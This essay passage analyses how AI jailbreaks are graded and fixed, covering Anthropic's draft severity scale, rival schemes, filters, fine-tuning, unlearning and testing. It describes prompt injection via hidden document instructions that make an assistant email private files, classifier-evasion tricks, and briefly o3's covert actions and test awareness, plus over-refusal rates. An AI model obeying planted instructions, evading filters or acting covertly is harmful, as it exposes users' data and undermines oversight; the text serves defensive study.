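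The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one before. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same |
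| Breadth | On how many distinct attack tasks does the technique work? | Many targets or kinds of attack | A single vulnerability (0) |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much human effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | Works on a single prompt, or by the second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret (0) |

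The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponisation, concern different skills. A jailbreak might require an expert at manipulating chatbots and then give that person hacking abilities far beyond their own. Such a jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one working exploit out of ten still needs much of an expert's judgement.

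The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. That level is a floor: the grader can raise it but cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it, and allows others:

- One output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a new critical hole in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
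- No fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a materially greater risk.

Anthropic's examples at the two extremes are fairly uncontroversial. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many attack tasks as CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 when it comes straight from ordinary tutorials.

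The severity level is meant to guide the response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging component used in many Java programs. Anthropic uses it to show how a jailbreak's severity grade can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

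A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have given attackers a way into an enormous number of systems. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability then. The jailbreak would therefore have scored high on capability gain and been graded at a severe level.

Suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and gets the same answer. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker's capability gain is zero. Grading therefore stops at CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try.

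This is a sensible way to grade a jailbreak's output, but it can underrate the technique that produced it. Careful finders often demonstrate a jailbreak on something old and harmless to avoid creating a new danger. If a grader scores only that demonstration, the stop rule ends the process before anyone considers breadth, and a technique that could also find unknown vulnerabilities gets a zero. To apply the rule fairly, the developer has to try the technique on harder tasks before scoring capability gain.

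### Problems with the draft

The moving baseline creates a problem when several models share a weakness. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help after the same kind of jailbreak, each company could point to the other four as "widely available" alternatives and score its own model's capability gain at zero. Each score would be correct in the narrow sense that fixing one model alone would achieve little, but all five models would remain unfixed. A grader who assessed the whole market would reach a different answer.

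Grades also need dates, because readers can learn little about today's danger from a bare "CJS-2" in a report from last spring. A severe finding may become trivial once free tools catch up, as with Log4Shell, and a trivial one can become serious if other developers repair their models. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score as soon as someone posts it online.

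Adding the scores can also give jailbreaks of very different severity the same total. A jailbreak that scores the maximum of 4 on capability gain and zero on everything else ties with one that scores 1 on every axis, although the first could have severe consequences and the second is mild throughout. The grader can use discretion to raise the first one's rating, but a scale is largely meant to reduce the need for discretion.

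The treatment of retries is also questionable. A jailbreak that works 15% of the time succeeds after about seven tries on average, and a script can make those tries with hardly any human effort. The need for retries should lower the score only when something makes retrying difficult, such as a developer closing accounts after repeated blocked requests.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the axes ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The developer often does not know what its customers have connected to the model, so deployers would have to adjust the grade themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most will not, because most never adjusted CVSS scores for their own systems.

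The draft covers only cyber misuse. Its structure could also apply to chemical and biological weapons, with textbooks and other models as the baseline. However, testing whether an answer helps someone make a pathogen is far harder and more dangerous than running an exploit on a spare computer. The structure would not work for flattery, because nobody gains a capability from it.

### Rival schemes

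Shortly before Anthropic published its draft, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed four axes of its own in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Three measure how many requests and subjects a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. The fourth, "depth", has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale. It separates a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that lasts through a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. This is a useful addition because an attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole intrusion needs the jailbreak to keep working throughout. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes.

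OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is developing a scoring system for AI agents. A grader starts with the technical severity of a flaw, then scores ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the features raise the result. They include how freely the agent acts without human approval and how many outside tools it controls. This supplies the deployment context that Resilient Cyber finds missing from Anthropic's draft. (Its author helped found the OWASP project and would like the jailbreak scale to move there.)

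Under OWASP's scheme, an agent that responds differently to identical inputs gets a higher risk score, while under Anthropic's, a jailbreak that needs many retries gets a lower one. Both choices make some sense, because unpredictability makes an agent harder to defend and an attack less reliable. But a flaw that works in 15% of attempts could score higher under one scheme and lower under the other, so it would be safer to report the measured rate next to either score.

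0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses its own CVSS-like score to sort hundreds of submissions a month. It has added seven attributes for harms the score had missed and connected its software to two widely used testing tools. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating in November based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google belong to the Forum, so its proposal probably has the best chance of wide use among the largest American developers.

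FAR.AI grades a model's safeguards as a whole by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to break them reliably. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar figure is easier to compare across companies than a level from 0 to 4, but it doesn't measure harm. A cheap jailbreak of a weak model may do less harm than an expensive jailbreak of a strong one.

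### Who should do the grading

In all bounties run by developers, the developer also decides how severe a flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. Developers often use rubrics that finders never see, and a finding that one company would give its top severity rating might be rated minor by another.

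The CJS scale improves on this by making the criteria public, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome. Its floor rule prevents a developer from lowering the calculated level, but this helps less than it appears to because the developer also chooses the four scores that produce that level. Outsiders might worry about this given Anthropic's recent history. It judged the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension to be minor, largely because weaker models could do the same things, and then drafted a scale on which that fact lowers the grade towards zero. The reasoning seems sound to me in outline, but it would be more convincing from someone whose product had not been at stake.

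Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. A finder who disputes a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count overrides in published statistics. In the longer term, their proposed clearinghouse would do the grading.

CNAS would involve the government sooner. It wants the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test other companies' models and assess the severity. Testing other companies' models would address the problem of five companies each using the others as an excuse. But officials who can restrict a model have an interest in how severity is graded, so a finder or developer should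 be able to challenge their assessment too.

Developers have good reasons to grade first. They have the logs and the exact version of the model, and an urgent report can't wait for a panel to meet. An independent body would also need enough staff to regrade every jailbreak, and would probably fall behind, as NIST did with the national vulnerability database (Cimpanu, 2026, *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs*). It would be more practical for the developer to give a provisional grade within days, and for outsiders to review the disputed grades, the most serious findings and a random sample of the rest.

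### Small harms to millions of people

These scales are not much help in grading a chatbot that encourages some users' delusions. CVSS scores damage to systems, and this flaw damages none. The flaw is also outside the scope of the CJS scale. The CNAS axes measure how many people can use a jailbreak, but the important number here is how many people the chatbot harms.

A grader could start by estimating how many people the flaw seriously harms. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a week with the chatbot about their emotional troubles, and it encourages a delusion in 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If one in 1,000 of those leads to serious harm, such as someone stopping essential medication, the flaw seriously harms about ten people a week, or about 170 over four months of retraining.

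The developer can measure the first two figures by sampling real conversations. The last figure is mostly guesswork. If it were one in 100, the flaw would harm 100 people a week, and if it were one in 100,000, it would harm one person every ten weeks. A grade should show that range, because a single number would imply more precision than the estimate has.

Multiplying harm by the number of users can also give silly results, such as ranking a chatbot that slightly irritates 100 million people above one that drives a few to suicide. One way to avoid this is to keep two grades, one for the worst plausible harm to a single person and one for the number of people likely to suffer serious harm before a fix arrives. The higher grade would set the priority, because averaging the two would hide a few disastrous conversations among a huge number of harmless ones.

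The severity calculation should not include a comparison with other chatbots, because even if they flatter their users just as much, that does not reduce the harm this one has done. An outside grader would need the developer's usage figures. A researcher with an ordinary account can estimate how often the chatbot encourages a delusion in test conversations, but only the developer knows whether people have a thousand such conversations a week or ten million.

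## Choosing a fix

After developer B confirms and grades the hidden-instruction flaw, B has to decide how to fix it. Any fix B could release this week would probably leave the weights unchanged. Changing the weights takes longer and is more likely to disrupt something else.

| Fix | Who can make it | Rough time | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or switch off a tool | Developer or deployer | Minutes to hours | The flaw itself |
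| Add or retrain a safety classifier | Developer, cloud host or deployer | A day to two weeks | The flaw, for any request that gets past the classifier |
| Fine-tune the model | Anyone with the weights | Days to weeks | Most of the knowledge behind the bad answers |
| Edit the weights or remove knowledge | Anyone with the weights | Days to weeks | Related knowledge, which may be enough to rebuild the answer |
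| Retrain on different data | Developer | Months | Abilities that the model also picks up from other data |

The times for changing the weights are estimates, and they depend mostly on how thoroughly the developer tests the result before release.

### Changing the instructions

B could add a sentence to its system prompt telling the assistant never to obey instructions it finds in a document. This takes minutes and adds only a little text for the model to process with each request. The insurer could add the same sentence to its own prompt without waiting for B. But the model receives that sentence in the same input as the attacker's text, so an attacker can look for wording that overrides it.

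General instructions seem to do little, at least in small models. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding "Generate safe responses" to the input of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, reduced toxic output only marginally. An instruction to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce gender bias in another small model. Current models follow instructions much better, and B's sentence is more specific, so it would probably help more. Relying on it alone would still be unwise when the flaw can expose a customer's files.

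Arif and colleagues had more success with a trained prefix, a set of numbers that takes up the space of 50 words or word-pieces at the start of the input. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, until the model answers more like a safer one. Models with the prefix came close to the safer models on toxicity and bias. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix added only 0.003% to the number of parameters, so a developer could easily send it to everyone who had downloaded the weights. That makes it attractive for open-weight models, where the developer can't install a filter on other people's machines. However, users can easily leave the prefix off, so it protects only people who want a safer model.

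Switching off a tool is cruder but much more reliable. If the assistant can't send email, no hidden instruction can make it email anyone's files. The insurer would lose its automatic replies to customers, and the assistant would still follow hidden instructions to use its other tools.

### Putting a filter in front of the model

When someone reports a new attack, the developer can add examples of it to a safety classifier's training data, along with harmless requests that look similar, and retrain the classifier. This leaves the main model unchanged, so its answers to permitted requests are as good as before. But the model still has the flaw, so the attack works whenever it gets past the classifier or someone runs the model without one.

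Filters also block legitimate requests, and harmful requests are so rare that even a filter with a small error rate can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. About one in 100 blocked requests is harmful, and ten harmful requests still get through every day.

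Whether that is acceptable depends on the flaw. Most people would probably accept 100,000 unnecessary refusals to block 990 requests for nerve-agent instructions, but not to block 990 requests for rude limericks. The developer can change the balance by adjusting how dangerous a request must look before the filter blocks it. Anthropic calls the blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

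A better filter can reduce both kinds of error. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this type, which raised the refusal rate on real Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. On the imaginary service above, it would refuse about 38,000 extra requests a day. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its successor flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial that blocked nothing. On the same service, that would be 5,000 requests a day, including any it was right to flag.

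The newer system checks traffic in two stages, and so uses less than one-fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier would need to examine every conversation. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while answering. It adds almost no computing, so it can run on every conversation. A stronger check then runs only on the conversations that the probe flags as suspicious, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't inconvenience anyone. The probe needs access to the model's internals, so a deployer such as the insurer could add a separate classifier but normally not a probe.

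Attackers had beaten the first system by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that examines each answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious holes in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but this is weak evidence of improvement. At the old rate, testers would have expected about four holes in 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer about one time in five by chance.

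The evidence for the final two-stage system is stronger. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers also have a fairly narrow scope, since Anthropic trained them to recognise material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

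### The dispute over speed

Google does not think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this statement, reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment behind that reply. The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per type, and the researchers used these, with ordinary harmless requests, to retrain a filter. The retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, meant to imitate attackers adapting to the defence, by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly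 more harmless requests than before.

When the researchers retrained the filter without the generated variations, original and altered attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set. A defence that added protective text to each user's prompt did better than the filter at first, but improved very little with more examples. Another defence, which blocked requests containing certain patterns of text, stopped the original attacks well but the altered ones much less well. A developer that only blocks the wording in a report should likewise expect altered versions of the attack to get through more often than the original.

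A 15-fold reduction may not be enough to stop a persistent attacker. If an altered attack originally worked 60% of the time, it would now work 4% of the time, and an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With the 240-fold reduction, that chance would be about 12%. The developer therefore also needs to detect repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them.

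The experiment used models from 2024 and attacks that researchers already knew. More recent work tests the idea on live traffic. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor, whose staff co-wrote the paper, has used to update its commercial filter since April. An update takes 16 to 24 hours:

- Staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples.
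- AI agents write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in five hours, and check them in another three.
- Retraining the filter takes six hours on eight powerful chips, and sometimes a further eight hours of corrective training.

Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. One threat was a set of requests for help with gambling. The old filter caught 43% of them and wrongly blocked 18% of similar but harmless requests, while the retrained filter caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. Retraining can also make a filter less strict. Because some jailbreaks use role-play, the old filter had blocked two thirds of harmless role-play requests. The retrained filter blocked fewer than 2%.

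The system failed twice against the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, and Sangfor handed that threat to human staff. The system also can't yet handle attacks that develop over a long conversation.

Speed also depends on somebody noticing the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that an existing filter caught only 50%, 20% and 12% of three styles of attack that were new to it, and proposed a filter that retrains itself when requests look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested that approach, it never reacted to two new categories of misinformation, because the requests looked ordinary. For threats like these, Sangfor relied mainly on reports from customers. A developer that discourages jailbreak reports therefore loses much of the benefit of being able to retrain a filter in a day.

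Google still has a point, because research by one of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A developer can block each class of jailbreak within a day or so and still have many left to fix. Peng and colleagues accept that a rapid response suits failures that do little damage individually, but may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm. Anthropic's severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that no one can fix soon.

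The two sides are mostly describing different problems. Google's description fits the underlying weakness, which nobody has removed from any large model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right about individual reported attacks, which a developer can usually block within days. Slow repair is therefore a weak reason for refusing reports.

### Fine-tuning the model

B's filter doesn't protect the insurer, because the insurer's cloud host runs B's model without it. To protect users wherever the model runs, B has to change the model and persuade the host to install the new version.

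In fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of the situations that caused trouble, pairs each with the desired answer, and trains the model further until it gives that kind of answer. LoRA, a common shortcut, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training may take only hours, but collecting good examples and testing the new version take longer because the change can affect every user and subject.

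Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal, as when it reduced o3's covert actions, though some of that reduction came from the model recognising that it was being tested. Fine-tuning is also a better fix for flattery than a filter. A filter would have to distinguish harmful encouragement from ordinary kindness, and blocking a reply to someone in distress could itself do harm.

The training method affects a fix's side effects. Arif and colleagues trained their prefix with two methods that developers also use for fine-tuning. Imitating a safer model's answers kept the writing fluent but improved safety only a little, while training on pairs of better and worse answers improved safety but made the writing worse. They got answers that were both safe and fluent only by using the two methods in turn. They also found that the prefix improved safety about as much as LoRA with roughly 200 times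 fewer trained parameters, so fine-tuning is not always worth the extra disruption. But the models were small, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that methods like LoRA can achieve larger gains because they change the model's internal processing.

Training a model to refuse a question usually doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer it. A new jailbreak may still elicit the answer, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusal away. The training can also make the model refuse questions it should answer, such as the student's questions about pesticides.

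### Editing the weights or removing knowledge

A jailbreak can't extract dangerous knowledge that a model doesn't have. Researchers have tried two main ways of removing this knowledge. One is to find the weights that contribute most to a particular answer and change them directly. The other, usually called unlearning, trains the model to do badly on a dangerous subject while also training it on everything else to preserve its other abilities.

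Both are difficult because a model stores different subjects in the same weights, and dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary knowledge. A model with the recipe for a poison removed may still be able to derive it from general chemistry. Results so far are also discouraging. Peng and colleagues mention representation rerouting, a 2024 method that disrupts the internal activity leading to harmful answers. It made models substantially more robust in tests, but attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release.

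Some of the best evidence on collateral damage comes from work on a related technique, activation steering, which adjusts the model's activations rather than its weights to push it towards refusing. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which eight open-weight models had given detailed harmful answers. For each case they generated 19 variations of the harmful request, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its alarming words. A precise repair would make the model refuse the harmful variations and answer the harmless requests.

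The researchers tried four steering methods on four of the models. Methods that reliably stopped the harmful variations could also make a model refuse many of the harmless requests, even when its score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, stayed almost the same. A developer that checked only whether the attack still worked and whether the MMLU score had dropped would have considered such a fix a success.

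Canesse and colleagues did not test permanent changes to the weights, which might be either more or less precise. But overlap between subjects is a problem for both approaches, so a developer that removes knowledge should check for damage to closely related subjects. For example, removing a model's knowledge of nerve agents is more likely to harm its answers about toxicology than its answers about tax accounting.

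### Retraining on different data

The slowest fix is to train the model again without the material that caused the problem. Arif and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers typically released major versions once or twice a year. Releases have sped up since, but retraining still can't fix a flaw reported just after training ends until the next round. Retraining is also by far the most expensive option, and it produces a new model, which may have flaws the old one didn't.

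When the Chinese AI company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it provided an unusually clear measurement of what this can achieve. Moonshot puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so repeating even part of its training is a serious undertaking. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. It traced this to security material in the general data from the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the later stage, when the model learned by trial and error (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

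Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the cuts on recently published flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

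Removing the data therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2). The released model failed twice as many tasks as the unrestricted version, 19% instead of 9.5%, which might matter to an attacker with one particular target but would make little difference to one who can choose among many. Removing the data probably had so little effect because a model that learns to write and debug software well also learns much of the skill needed to break it.

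Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The unrestricted version of Moonshot's model would have exceeded that score and the released version did not, so Moonshot met its goal. The result should still disappoint a regulator who hoped that removing data would make an open model harmless. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives a before-and-after figure for ordinary coding, so it is hard to say how much the cuts affected legitimate users.

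Removing training data would probably work better for knowledge that appears in few other places, such as the details of handling a particular pathogen, than for a skill like hacking, which draws on all of programming. For open-weight models, it also has an advantage over a filter because every copy includes the change. Someone with enough hacking data and computing power could still train the skill back in.

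### A first mitigation and a lasting fix

A developer's first mitigation should be the quickest measure that stops the reported attack and reasonable variations on it, without blocking more legitimate requests than the severity justifies. For the hidden instruction, B could start today by switching off the assistant's email whenever it reads an outside document, then turn it back on once a retrained filter works. For a weapons jailbreak, a strict filter is worth many unnecessary refusals. For flattery, a change to the system prompt may be the only measure that helps this week.

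The developer should choose the lasting fix separately, because the fastest measure seldom deals with the cause. A filter can be good enough for a hosted model if the developer keeps updating it, and spam filters have worked this way for decades. The developer should plan to change the weights if people run the model without the filter, if attackers keep finding variations faster than the developer can retrain the filter, or if a single successful attack could kill many people, since even the 99% filter in the earlier example lets through ten harmful requests a day. If no change to the weights works well enough, the developer has to decide whether to keep offering the model or the feature.

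A developer that deploys a temporary measure should write down, the same day, what will replace it and in which release. Otherwise the measure can easily become permanent, because the complaints stop and the engineers move on to the next report. The clearest sign of this is that a model trained after the flaw was reported still has it when the measure is switched off. If B's next model still emails private files to strangers once B removes the filter, B had a chance to fix the cause and didn't. It should then list the flaw as open and plan to maintain the filter indefinitely. Outsiders usually can't switch the filter off to check, so B would have to publish the result or let an auditor run the test.

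## Checking that a fix works and has broken nothing else

Suppose B has retrained its filter and wants to switch the assistant's email back on. B should run five checks before release and a sixth afterwards:

1. Repeat the reported case many times, with the same settings.
2. Try reworded and related cases, such as the same instruction in French, or one that tells the assistant to delete files instead of emailing them.
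3. Have an outsider run cases that B has never seen.
4. Count refusals of legitimate requests, especially those that resemble the attack.
5. Rerun the general tests that the old version passed.
6. Watch live use.

The checks that need the fewest resources come first, so B can abandon a bad fix early. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is only for show unless the organisation also fixes what it finds and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

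### Learning the example and not the class

A filter can block the exact document in the report and still miss a translation of it. B trains the filter on attacks and harmless documents, and any rule that separates the two does well in training. One such rule is "this text tells the assistant to send files to a stranger", and another is "this text contains the words 'forward all attachments'". If every attack in the training data contains those words, both rules score perfectly, and B can't tell from the weights which one the filter has learned.

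A filter that has learned only the attack's wording will miss the French version. It will also block the insurer's staff handbook if the handbook quotes the phrase as a warning. B can therefore test for this problem with both attacks that avoid the original words and harmless documents that contain them.

More varied training examples make the wording a less reliable clue, which is probably why generated variations helped so much in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. But if the same language model writes both B's training examples and B's tests, they may have the same gaps. For example, if that model never writes an attack in Turkish, neither the training examples nor the tests will include one.

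### Cases the developer has not seen

An outsider can write tests without those gaps, or hold back some of the original cases, as Transluce reserves the right to do.

Suppose the researcher has 100 working variations of the hidden instruction. She shuffles them, gives B 70 and keeps 30. If the repaired assistant then fails on one of B's 70 and nine of her 30, B has mostly fixed the examples it saw. The shuffling matters because the same gap would prove little if she had kept the 30 hardest cases. Holding cases back leaves B with fewer examples to learn from, so for a dangerous flaw, she should hand over the rest as soon as she has run the test.

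Testing a hosted model puts held-back cases in the developer's logs, so they don't stay secret for long. Anthropic keeps all prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts for this reason. An evaluator who expects several rounds of repair should save some cases for each round.

Repeating a published test gives weaker evidence. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. A May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often tried even on extreme topics, and the researchers told Google. In a later version, attempts fell by about 50 percentage points in categories such as physical violence. The researchers tested each version on the same topics, which made the comparison fair but doesn't show how the model would handle new ones.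 They partly credit their own research for the improvement, but Google may have had other reasons for the change.

### How many tests a fix needs

Suppose reworded instructions succeed 5% of the time on the old version, and B believes the new filter has cut this to 1%. A standard approximation gives the number of tests, n, that B needs to run on each version to tell this drop apart from chance:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

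Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the fix. The 1.96 gives B at most a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives B an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or about 280 tests of each version. B would expect about 14 failures from the old version and three from the new one.

A small set of tests is easy to pass by luck. The unrepaired version would have a 36% chance of passing all of 20 tests. If B only wants to show that the new failure rate is below 1%, the 3/n rule means that 300 tests without a failure are enough.

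Detecting a side effect often takes more tests than confirming the benefit. If the new filter doubles refusals of legitimate requests from 0.5% to 1%, B needs about 4,700 tests of each version for the same chance of noticing. A developer that runs 300 tests for each purpose would probably confirm the fix and miss the extra refusals. On a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day, the filter would wrongly refuse another 50,000 a day. B can often use fewer tests by giving both versions the same requests and examining only the answers that changed.

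*Enmo Safety* (2026) shows how small tests can mislead. It describes an automated system that proposes changes to a model's safety instructions and tests each one for unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. In a trial on Claude Haiku 4.5, one accepted change cut these refusals from 33.3% to 26.7% without adding unsafe answers.

Measuring both was sensible, but the test had only about 90 cases, so a single unsafe answer produced an unsafe rate of 1.1%. The system rejected two changes that raised the count to two and three unsafe answers (2.2% and 3.3%). Even if a change had no effect and the true rate stayed at one in 90, two or more unsafe answers would appear about a quarter of the time. The system also initially rejected a useful change because a platform error had deleted one test case, and one failure in 89 is a higher rate than one in 90. The researchers changed the rule to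 compare only the cases that both versions had answered.

### What updates have broken

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early study of drift in chatbots. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that this approach required thousands of queries and compared versions that were openly different. The approach could not show whether a provider had changed a model without saying so.

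A better average score is not enough to show that an update has broken nothing. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that an update could raise average accuracy while making some previously correct answers wrong. For example, if the old version got 800 questions out of 1,000 right and the new one gets 840, the update may have corrected 90 answers and broken 50, which is a regression for any deployer whose product relies on one of those 50.

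The researchers looked for a warning sign, such as the model's confidence, that would predict which answers would get worse. No single sign worked across all the tasks. B therefore has to compare old and new answers case by case, and the insurer should keep its own set of claim documents to run through the model again after every update.

A new model version can change how often harmless requests are refused, even while harmful answers stay rare. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both on ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, unnecessary refusals rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. A developer that tracked only harmful answers would have missed the change. Behaviour varied less within a model family than between families, so an older version's results are a reasonable guide to where to look.

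Other updates have reduced refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. Claude's frequent refusals had contributed to its low harm scores, so a harm score is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

Newer versions of a model can also be less safe. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested whether models would perform ordinary tasks, such as translation, on harmful text. One update to GPT-3.5 Turbo and one to GPT-4 Turbo scored worse than the versions they replaced. Both models are now old, but a developer can't assume that its latest release has kept every earlier improvement.

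Some problems appear only in live use. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. B could give the new version to 1% of users first and compare their rates of refusals and complaints with everyone else's. It would still need to review a sample of conversations, because users seldom complain about a successful attack they didn't notice.

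### Finding out which version answered

An outsider who retests B's assistant needs to know that the repaired version is answering.

| Method | What it requires | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version label | The provider's word | Which version the provider claims to run | Whether the claim is true |
| Repeated queries over time | An ordinary account | That something changed | What changed, or why |
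| Comparison with a reference copy | The genuine model's weights | That another model probably gave some of the answers | That no substitution took place |
| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips and the provider's cooperation | That nobody has tampered with the running code | Whether the code is safe |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider's cooperation and a lot of computing | Which weights produced a particular reply | Whether those weights are safe |

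A model's label can mislead testers even when the provider doesn't intend it to. In January 2026, the cloud host Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. It announced the change in a public changelog, but a customer who missed the entry could have kept using the old name. When Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered instead, and professional testers couldn't readily tell, so someone checking a fix to Fable 5 might have been testing Opus.

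Statistical tests can detect unannounced changes to a model. In a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs access companies' models, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent sets of 24 readings.

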